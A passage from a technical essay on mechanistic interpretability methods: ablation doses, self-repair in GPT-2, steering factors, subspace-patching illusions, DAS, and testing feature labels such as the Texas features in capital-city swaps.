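This is because the neurons' activations hardly varied between questions. A typical neuron's activation on one question differed by 0.12 from its average on the others, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Exchanging values between questions therefore moved each neuron only about a twentieth as far as zeroing it did. If the margin responds roughly in proportion, it should change by only about 1%.

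The neurons were not necessary for the right answer, because 73% of the margin remained without them, and none of the 4,096 subsets reduced it by even half. About a quarter of the margin did require a fairly constant signal from them, as opposed to no signal at all. No measurable part of it required the information specific to Paris or Stockholm in their activations. The comparison with random neurons could not have shown this, because random neurons do not supply a steady signal that later layers depend on. Yavuz's experiment is small and drew only one random group per question, but the difference between using zeros and using real values is too large for that to matter much.

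Writing in zeros and writing in real values sometimes give similar results. When Yavuz tested two-step questions on the larger Qwen3-1.7B, writing in values from an unrelated question did about as much damage as writing in zeros. You can't tell from a zero ablation alone whether real values would do similar damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on a single scale. They take two matched prompts with opposite answers and record the component's activation on each. If *m* is the midpoint of the two activations, and Δ is the activation on the second prompt minus that on the first, then writing in a value *v* during a run on the first prompt amounts to a dose of

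2(*m* − *v*) / Δ.

The component's normal activation has a dose of 1, and its activation on the other prompt has a dose of −1. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.6 on the first prompt and 2.4 on the second. The midpoint is 2.5 and Δ is −0.2, so setting the neuron to zero in a run on the first prompt is a dose of −25. In a run on the second prompt, the sign of Δ is reversed and the dose is +25. The same intervention therefore pushes the first run far beyond the opposite answer's value and the second far in the direction of its own answer. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the data determine the dose in such experiments, and that the experimenter usually doesn't know it.

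This problem should affect transcoder features less, because each is already zero on most prompts. Setting the Texas features to zero puts them in the state they are presumably in when the prompt is about Oakland. The problem remains for features that are active on every prompt of a task, such as a feature for maths problems.

Neuroscientists have had a similar difficulty. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy and colleagues (2015) temporarily silenced a brain area in songbirds, which badly disrupted the birds' learned song. When they permanently destroyed the same area, the song recovered within days. They found that the sudden silencing had disturbed a second area, which controls song and normally receives input from the silenced one. The first result had suggested that the birds needed the silenced area to sing, but they could recover their song without it.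 An ablation in a language model is always sudden in this way, because the model's weights stay fixed and later layers can't adapt to the loss. Gomez-Marin (2017) objected more broadly to neuroscientists treating demonstrations of necessity and sufficiency as the gold standard for explaining behaviour.

### Other components can make up for the loss

Suddenly silencing a component can make it look more important than it is, but removing it can also make it look less important. Wang and colleagues found the standard example in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Three attention heads, which they called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. If a researcher removes them, eight backup heads make up for much of the loss.

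Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers eliminated their direct contribution to the output, but the margin between the two names fell by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This resembles the OR arrangement, although the backups are not completely idle in the normal run.

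The three name movers are not necessary under any threshold above 11% of the margin. This conclusion is correct about whether the model can do without them, but misleading about what they do in an ordinary run.

To estimate the missing part, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight backups at their normal outputs, so the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads fixed instead lowered it by 0.27 on average, but this varied so much (±0.37) that the comparison is rather imprecise. They also looked for backups without using the published list, by ranking each head by how much more its removal mattered once the name movers were gone. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time. The figure was 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model, and chance would give 50%.

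McGrath and colleagues reported similar compensation in a larger model in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite McGrath and colleagues' estimate that the compensation made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 1 to the answer's logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair, as they called it, is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to normalisation, which scales up the rest of the residual stream when a large contribution is removed. Newer measurements suggest that this part is small, at least in the cases studied. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups retained about 80% of their growth in importance. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they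 checked.

Ahmad and colleagues also propose a different explanation for the rest. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already active and counteracting the removed component. Removing it also removes the signal they were responding to, so they counteract less and the output falls less than expected. Rushing and Nanda had already described some neurons that behave this way, but a single ablation can't distinguish a component that activates only when another is removed from one that always responds in proportion to the other's output.

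To separate the two, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. They asked four open models to judge statements as true or false, and found that in each model one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values on the matching statement with the opposite verdict, and measured the contribution of later components at each step. A component that switched on only after a loss would stay level for a while and then rise. A permanent opponent would follow a straight line:

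contribution = *own* + *γ* × dose,

where *own* is the component's contribution at a dose of 0, and *γ* is negative if it opposes the original signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these the slope was negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In the GPT-2 small circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

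This is good evidence that much of what looks like emergency repair happens because components that were already opposing the answer now oppose it less. But the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and the linear relationship holds only for activations in the natural range. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides some support from another model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten attention heads one at a time, heads that normally suppress the predicted token lost nearly all of their suppressing effect. Backup heads also responded more strongly, so reduced opposition may not explain all of the repair.

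An ablation may have a small effect because a backup component takes over, in which case the model has a second way of producing the answer. But if the effect is small because a component that normally opposes the answer now opposes it less, the model may have only one way of producing it. This opposition may also help explain why Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small reduced the margin by less than removing only the 26 heads of the published circuit.

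Anthropic's feature experiments prevent some of this repair. They freeze attention patterns, so a backup head can't change where it attends, and constrained patching also stops the MLP layers in the patched range from responding. A feature could therefore seem more necessary than it would if the whole model could react. Letting the whole model react is a better test of whether it can manage without the feature, while freezing parts of it comes closer to measuring what the feature ordinarily contributes.

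### Why a steering factor of −1 is not removal

Testing whether a component is necessary means checking what happens without it. Researchers who study features often use negative steering factors instead. A factor of −1 changes the feature's contribution by twice as much as removing the feature does, and a factor of −5 changes it by six times as much. Any negative factor makes the feature oppose what it used to support. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run, so no prompt could put the feature in this state.

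Reversing a component's sign can make it look necessary when it isn't. In the OR version of the toy model, removing A leaves *x* = 0 + 1 = 1, and the unit stays at 1. Multiplying A by −1 gives *x* = −1 + 1 = 0, and the unit falls to 0. The behaviour fails because the reversed A cancels B's contribution, even though B is intact and sufficient on its own.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the result depended on the size of the suppression factor. Their 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A group of features labelled "say _A" in the attribution graph seems to promote outputs with an A in the second position. Suppressing this group with a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the score for "DAG", but a factor of −5 had a visible effect. They explain that "say _A" contains only one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six, and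 that "say _A" affects the output mainly through another group, "say DA_".

The result at −5 is evidence that the feature can influence the answer, but not that the answer depends on the feature's presence. If anything, the result at −1 suggests that it doesn't. That change was twice the size of removing the feature and had little effect, so removal would presumably have had even less.

A reasonable argument for using large factors is that a feature may capture only part of a mechanism. If a feature carried one third of a signal, multiplying its contribution by −2 would change that contribution by three times its size and cancel the whole signal, which would amount to removing the complete mechanism. If the feature carried the entire signal, the same factor would reverse the signal and double it. The experiments do not measure what share of the mechanism the feature carries, so we cannot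 tell which of these happened.

Ameisen and colleagues also doubt that necessity is always the right standard, calling it "a somewhat restrictive notion". They often find several mechanisms contributing to the same answer in parallel, and a mechanism can be important even if the model would give the same answer without it. This seems right. In the toy model's additive case, for example, A supplies 1 of the 2.5 units whether or not removing it would change the answer. This is a reason to report how much a component contributes, under both removal and restoration, but not to lower the standard for calling it necessary.

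The Texas features are probably a case of this kind, since the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin" (the next section discusses whether the model ordinarily relies on either route). Lindsey's team suppressed the features with a factor of −2, but a factor of 0 would test necessity directly. Zeroing features often has little effect, so the model might well still answer "Austin".

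## Does the edited model reach its answer by the route it normally uses?

The California swap shows that the model can get from a state's features to the right capital, but not that it ordinarily gets from Dallas to Austin through its Texas features. The edit creates activations that the prompt would not have produced, and these may trigger computations that play no part in the ordinary run but happen to give the predicted answer.

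### A patch that works through a silent unit

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how this can happen in a network with only three hidden units. Given a number *x*, the network sets the units to (*x*, 0, *x*), multiplies them by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adds up the results:

output = 0·*x* + 2·0 + 1·*x* = *x*

The network copies its input to the output through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input, but its weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second unit dormant because it could change the output but is 0 for every input.

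Suppose we want to make a run on *x* behave like a run on *x*′ by patching along a single direction. We measure how much the two hidden states differ along that direction, then add that amount of it to the state in the run on *x*. Take the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. The states differ by (*x*′ − *x*, 0, *x*′ − *x*), which is (*x*′ − *x*)/√2 along this direction. The patch therefore adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to each of the first two units:

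new state = ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*)

output = 0·(*x* + *x*′)/2 + 2·(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + 1·*x* = *x*′

With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the new state is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 4 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would give the same output, but here the third unit still holds 1. The patch transfers the difference between the two inputs from the first unit to the second, which changes the output. Patching only the first or only the second unit would not change the output, because the first has no effect on it and the second is 0 in both runs.

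### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal about which name comes first, and the name movers in later layers use it to attend to the right name. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the names. Copying the signal from one prompt to the other should make the model favour the wrong name.

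They looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream just after that layer.

| What they patched | Fall in the margin | Answers switched to the wrong name |
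|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole MLP transfers everything the layer computes about the order of the names, and it slightly raised the margin. Patching only one direction inside the layer lowered the margin by almost half, but most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the layer's output. Such parts are easy to find because the layer turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations don't affect its output. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with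 random numbers, which contain no learned information about names.

The residual-stream direction passes the same test, since removing its disconnected part hardly changes the patch's effect. Everything earlier layers contribute at that position must pass through the residual stream, so no route can bypass the patch there. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching for directions in such bottlenecks.

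### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject this description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object to the test of removing the disconnected part, which even the toy network's third unit fails. That unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along (0, 0.4, 0.2) alone, from 5 into 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

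That 20% comes from leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a patch along a direction requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse. The misleading direction also passes after rescaling, because a network with a single output has only one direction that matters, (0, 2, 1). So neither version of the test can separate the good direction from the misleading one in the toy network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

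Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The model completes about 92% of these sentences correctly, and the MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a null result. They point out that the margin can halve without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often carry the same signal, and that three components with an effect of this size would reverse the answer.

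If someone established a convincing case, Wu and colleagues would consider it "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Both sides agree that the patch changes the output. Their main disagreement is about which parts of a network an explanation should treat as separate. We can describe the toy network's states by their positions along three new axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, −1)/√3 and (−1, 1, −2)/√6. The first axis, which is the supposedly misleading direction, then carries the signal. The position along the second is always 0, and the third is disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the toy network makes either set of axes more real than the other.

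Makelov and colleagues see a reason to respect the boundaries between a transformer's components, because attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs. The MLP direction may still always contribute to the answer while another direction in the same layer cancels it. They think this unlikely, because their argument predicts such a pair in almost every MLP between two communicating components.

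They seem to be right about that, but the claim that the model normally answers through this layer fails either way. The layer's net contribution to the position signal is roughly zero, so the patch works either by activating something that is normally inactive or by disturbing contributions that normally cancel out. Wu and colleagues' reading still supports a weaker claim, that the network contains structure through which this direction can influence the answer.

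### Effects larger than the network's own

Even the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful, had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) investigated why patching a single direction so often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. They used 90 tasks from published work and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different answers. For each task and model, they trained a direction with DAS and compared its effect with that of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training and transfers only what the network computed there.

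Copying the whole of the last state before the output has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. The researchers call this the total effect. DAS is usually trained to make the other prompt's answer more probable, and directions learned this way had a median effect of 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When the researchers instead trained directions from the same starting points to match the total effect, their effects were typically within about 3% of it, so most of the excess comes from the training objective.

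Patching part of a state can change the output more than copying the whole state. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers, that the output is their sum, and that changing the prompt changes the state by (1, 0). Copying the whole state then raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the state by about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by about 1.21. The effect is larger because the patch alters the second number, which changing the prompt does not. The rest of the change, about (0.15, −0.35), would lower the output by about 0.21. If the output were the second number alone, copying the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) would raise the output by 0.5, which is another example of a dormant pathway.

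In the six smallest models, copying the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the change of prompt could reach. At 4,300 places, copying the direction changed the output even though copying the whole state, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

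One of the larger discrepancies comes from a film review whose sentiment the model judges. At the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state produced 9% of the total effect and the learned direction produced 86%. Holding all later attention patterns fixed removed nearly all of the difference, because the learned direction had made later positions attend more to the verb. Across all the places, fixed attention patterns removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the whole-state effect. Anthropic's feature experiments exclude this way of inflating an effect because they hold attention patterns fixed, but Birardi and Paulo's swaps don't exclude it.

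Comparing a direction with the whole state shows how much of the direction's effect the network itself produces at that place, but not whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden layer, so the comparison does not reveal the problem. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole state is not necessarily wrong, because it can carry the real signal and still have an exaggerated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that their result about parts adding up to a whole need not hold for sparse dictionaries, though the whole state remains a useful reference there.

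### Features injected above their usual strength

A transcoder is not trained to make its features change the answer, which removes one of the main causes of misleading directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the differences between the average states of two kinds of prompt had a summed effect of 0.88 times that of the whole states. Computing these differences also involves no training on the output.

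In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) built hidden routes into four models to measure how readily training an edit on the model's output finds them. They added units that stay silent on every test prompt, leaving the models' behavior there unchanged, but can alter the answer when an edit pushes a model into an unusual state. They then switched the units off to see which successful edits depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", between 81% and 100% of DAS's successful edits depended on the planted units, except when the researchers kept every affected neuron within its usual range.

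Features found without such training are still not safe. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct an example that uses only a difference of averages. Four-number states belong to class A or class B, and the network answers "A" if any of three units is active:

- unit 1: max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)
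- unit 2: max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3: max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the second B state activates unit 1, as the first A state does. Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which activates only unit 3. Both edits produce the answer "A", but the edit to the first B state does so through unit 3, which none of the four natural states activates.

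The fourth number has become negative there, which it never is in a natural state. Negative steering factors also make transcoder features negative, and large positive factors can produce unnatural states too. In the swap, a factor of 1 would give a California feature its natural strength, the activation it has on the Oakland prompt. Lindsey's team used factors of +2 or +8 in the swaps, and Grant and colleagues mention factors of up to 15 in the team's work. Birardi and Paulo's default was 20.

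Liu and Chen's results suggest that an edit's strength matters when a model has hidden routes. They trained directions on the unmodified Pythia models and applied them at up to four times the normal strength in the versions with planted units. Where the planted route pushed neurons out of their usual range, 39% to 63% of the successes on the "he" or "she" task got most of their effect from it. In models without planted units, they added differences of averages at up to five times the normal strength, and at most 0.2% of the successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual range. Routes that push neurons out of their usual range may be rare in practice, at least for edits of this size. But their check detects almost no routes that keep every neuron within its range and are unusual only in combination, so it can't rule those out.

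An accidental route is an unlikely explanation for the five state and country swaps, because it would have had to supply the right capital each time. The swaps are good evidence that the later layers can turn a region into its capital, but weaker evidence that they do so when the features are at their normal strength, especially for the three swaps that needed a factor of 8. A large factor matters less if the claim is only that the features are sufficient under the stated conditions.

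### Checking the route

Several checks can test whether an edit works through the expected steps. The three-unit network shows what each check detects. The table compares a patch of the third unit, the expected route, with the patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Both patches transfer the input 5 into a run on the input 1.

| Check | Third unit | Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| State after the patch | (1, 0, 5) | (3, 2, 1) |
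| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Output if we patch the whole hidden layer | 5 | 5 |
| Distance from the nearest natural state | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Value of the third unit (5 expected) | 5 | 1 |
| Output with the third unit held at 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Output with the second unit held at 0 | 5 | 1 |

Comparison with the whole component reveals the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, but not with the misleading patch here. The comparison still takes little compute, and a large effect from an edit within a component needs an explanation if the component as a whole has no effect.

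A short distance between the edited state and natural ones is not evidence that the model used its normal route. In the table, the misleading patch is closer to natural states than the patch of the third unit. Patching the third unit produces an unnatural state because the first unit keeps its old value, but this is harmless, since the first unit has no effect on the output. Liu and Chen found the same pattern in real models. They tested how often a distance measure would rank a success that depended on a planted route as more unusual than a genuine one, where guessing would give 50%. For two common measures, the figure was 21% to 46% on the "he" or "she" task and at most 62% on any task. They suggest that a hidden route lets small, ordinary-looking changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones. Keeping edits within natural values is still sensible.

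Looking at the steps in between is more informative. If the California features work through a group labelled "say Sacramento", that group should become about as active as it is on the Oakland prompt. Part of this response may follow from the set-up, so the knock-on effects matter most. An expected step can also respond without contributing to the answer. To test for this, the researcher holds the step at its original value and checks whether the effect disappears.

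The researcher should block a step that the rival route bypasses, because blocking "say Sacramento" would probably remove the answer whichever route led to it. If the effect survives the block, the edit may have worked through another route, or a backup may have replaced the blocked one.

The reverse test lets the expected steps respond and blocks everything unusual. Liu and Chen reran each edited model while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. Successes through planted routes then lost more margin than genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time when the route pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the figure fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones raised it to 73% to 85% in most of those cases, but it was still no better than guessing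 for Qwen2.5-7B on the "he" or "she" task.

The results of blocking also depend on the choice of units. With the rotated axes described earlier, both blocking tests in the table would favour the other patch. Blocking tests are most convincing for units that the model processes separately, such as neurons, each of which has its own threshold or similar nonlinearity. Transcoder features are units of the stand-in, so blocking them is a weaker test unless evidence from the original model's neurons supports the result.

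The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) includes a natural-pathway check for features from sparse dictionaries. In its worked example, the natural states are A = (2, 0, 1) and B = (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the second and third numbers. Patching from A into B along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (1, 1, 0), which has the same output as A, 1, but gets it from the second number instead of the third. A feature that responds to the sum of the first two numbers could therefore have an accurate label and pass the output test without being part of the natural route.

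Testing the disconnected and dormant parts separately checks whether the edited model uses its normal route. Patching the first number alone changes nothing, and neither does patching the second, because it is 0 in both states. Patching the third alone reproduces the output of 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature has a role in the model's mechanism. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests of alternative pathways, among other things. They also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally, and keeping the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct so that the edit changes only the chosen features.

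These checks could help separate the route through Texas from the shortcut on the Dallas prompt. A researcher could replace the Dallas features with the Oakland ones at their natural strength, and hold the Texas features at their original values and the California features at zero. If "Austin" stayed as probable as before, the city would seem to affect the answer mainly through the state. If "Austin" became much less probable, the shortcut, or another route that bypasses the state features, would matter too.

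## Does it show that the label is right?

Calling the Dallas experiment a swap of Texas for California assumes that the labels are correct. Lindsey's team changed the activation strengths of a set of features, and the feature names were the researchers' interpretation.

A label such as "Texas" combines three claims:

1. Input: the features become active when the text concerns Texas, and not otherwise.
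2. Output: when they are active, they push the model towards things connected with Texas.
3. Concept: "Texas" describes both the input and the output better than any other concept.

Steering mainly tests the output claim. Setting a feature's activation by hand overrides whatever the model computed from the text, so the later layers would react the same way even if the feature normally responded to oil prices. The experiment's only evidence about the input is that the Texas features were active on the Dallas prompt. The concept claim is the hardest to test because it depends on both the input and output claims and on a comparison with rival labels.

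### Rival labels for the Texas features

At least three other labels fit the California swap:

- "Say a Texan city": the features promote the names of cities in Texas, and "say a capital" selects Austin from among them. The California features do the same for Californian cities.
- "Southern US state": the features narrow the answer to the South, and the shortcut from Dallas supplies the rest.
- "The state this prompt asks about": the features are active when Texas is the state in question, but not when a text merely mentions it.

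Under each of these readings, suppressing the features makes "Austin" less probable, and the California features then supply "Sacramento". The swap result is therefore about as likely under any of the three as it is under "Texas" (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

The Georgia swap is more informative about one of them, that the Texas features stand for southern states in general. If they did, reversing them should have worked against "Atlanta" too, yet the model answered "Atlanta" with a probability of 78%. The probability of "Sacramento" was higher, 97%, at the same steering factor, so the Texas and Georgia features may still overlap somewhat.

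To tell all four labels apart, a researcher needs prompts on which their predictions differ. The table shows whether the features should be active anywhere in each prompt under each label.

| Prompt | "Texas" | "Say a Texan city" | "Southern US state" | "The state this prompt asks about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The state containing Dallas is | yes | no | yes | yes |
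| The capital of the state containing Savannah is | no | no | yes | no |
| Unlike Texas, the state containing Oakland has its capital in | yes | no | yes | no |

The first prompt, from the published experiment, doesn't distinguish any of the labels. Across the other three, each label implies a different pattern of activations, and the researcher only has to read the activations to see which pattern occurs. Steering can test the output claim on a question whose answer isn't a city. On "The state containing Oakland is", replacing the California features with the Texas ones should produce "Texas" if the label is right. Features that meant "say a Texan city" would promote "Houston" or "Dallas" instead.

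### A mislabelled feature in arithmetic

Ameisen and colleagues report a labelling mistake of their own. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, "_6 + _9" features respond to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and later "sum = _5" features respond to any sum ending in 5. When they relied on examples from ordinary texts, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum = _5" feature because of what followed it in those texts. The mistake is easy to make because the two numbers always add up to a number ending in 5.

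With addition, researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a grid. The plots for the two labels would look quite different. An ideal feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 is active on 100 problems, which form a regular grid of separate points. An ideal "sum = _5" feature is active on 1,000 problems, which form diagonal stripes. The labels differ on 900 problems, such as 32 + 43.

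An intervention on 36 + 59 would probably not have exposed the mistake. The "_6 + _9" features directly promote numbers ending in 5, and "sum = _5" features should do the same, so suppressing either group should disturb the last digit. When the researchers reversed the "_6 + _9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of about five, which fits both labels.

The difference matters because the two labels belong to different steps of the computation. Suppose that a feature reads directly from the two numbers, so that its input is one amount from the first number plus another from the second. Then

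input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4),

because both sides contain the same four amounts. If both inputs on the left exceed the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must exceed it too. A feature that is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 will therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. The model cannot compute a general "sum = 5" feature in one step, and the "_6 + _9" features are examples of the intermediate step it needs. Calling them "sum = _5" would hide that step.

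The suppression results for this problem could be misread in a similar way on the output side. Reversing the "_6" features gave 98, which on its own would seem to confirm that the model was now adding 9 to itself. The result of reversing the "_9" features contradicts that reading, because the answer was 91, not the 92 expected if the model were adding 6 to itself.

### What text examples can and cannot establish

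Ameisen and colleagues also found it hard to tell whether a feature responded only to certain inputs or merely seemed to because those inputs were common in their texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had described this problem in an older language model from Google. They looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron, number 221 in the last layer, in several sets of texts. The questions from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, the sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and the sentences from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

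The researchers then had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction in the model's activations. Across four collections of text, the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning, or even that it is special to the model.

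In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and scored each label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the highest-scoring labels. The neurons were active on 64% of the test sentences that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the sentences that activated the neurons fitted the labels. One neuron labelled as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

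Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the error almost never lowers the score. A tester who writes sentences containing "2001" would find the error immediately.

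They also tested the descriptions causally, with a design close to the Dallas swap. On prompts such as "The capital of Canada is", they set selected neurons to their values from a prompt about another country and checked whether the model then named that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons selected by their descriptions did about as well as random ones. Neurons selected by how closely their activations followed the relevant words did much better, so the layers did contain usable information that selecting by description missed.

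A high label score also has limits for features from sparse dictionaries, although these usually have clearer meanings than the neurons in these results. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Sparse autoencoders resemble transcoders but reconstruct a model's activations at one place. One language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in new excerpts activated the feature.

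In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores, especially the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, and the scores fell nearly to chance. The random models scored well because they preserve information about which word they are processing, so a feature that responds to "papers" is easy to describe correctly even in an untrained network.

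Heap and colleagues did distinguish trained from random models with a different measurement, which was how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most features stayed tied to one word or a few. Only trained models had features that responded to many different words and still fitted a description. The researchers conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found learned computations, not that the autoencoders fail on trained models. For the Texas features, activity on the word "Texas" is therefore weak evidence, and activity on texts that imply Texas without naming it, as the Dallas prompt does, is better evidence.

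### Detecting an input and controlling an output

A label that correctly describes what activates a feature may still be wrong about the feature's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) tested labels for inputs and outputs separately, on more than 12,000 features and neurons from four models. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers generated texts while amplifying the feature and while amplifying two random ones. A language model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

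Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, while those based on the tokens a feature promotes usually did better on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results on both tests.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for only 41. For 23, they captured different aspects of the feature and together gave a fuller account. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One feature, for example, is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding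 war", so neither "business" nor "war" alone is the right label.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's vector most promotes when converted directly into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how prominent the highest-ranked of these 20 tokens becomes when the researchers strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,". They scored 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models, 6,800 in total.

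| Feature | Input score | Output score | Effect of strong amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | The model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary" |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | The model repeats "hair"; at a lower strength it writes fluent text about hair |

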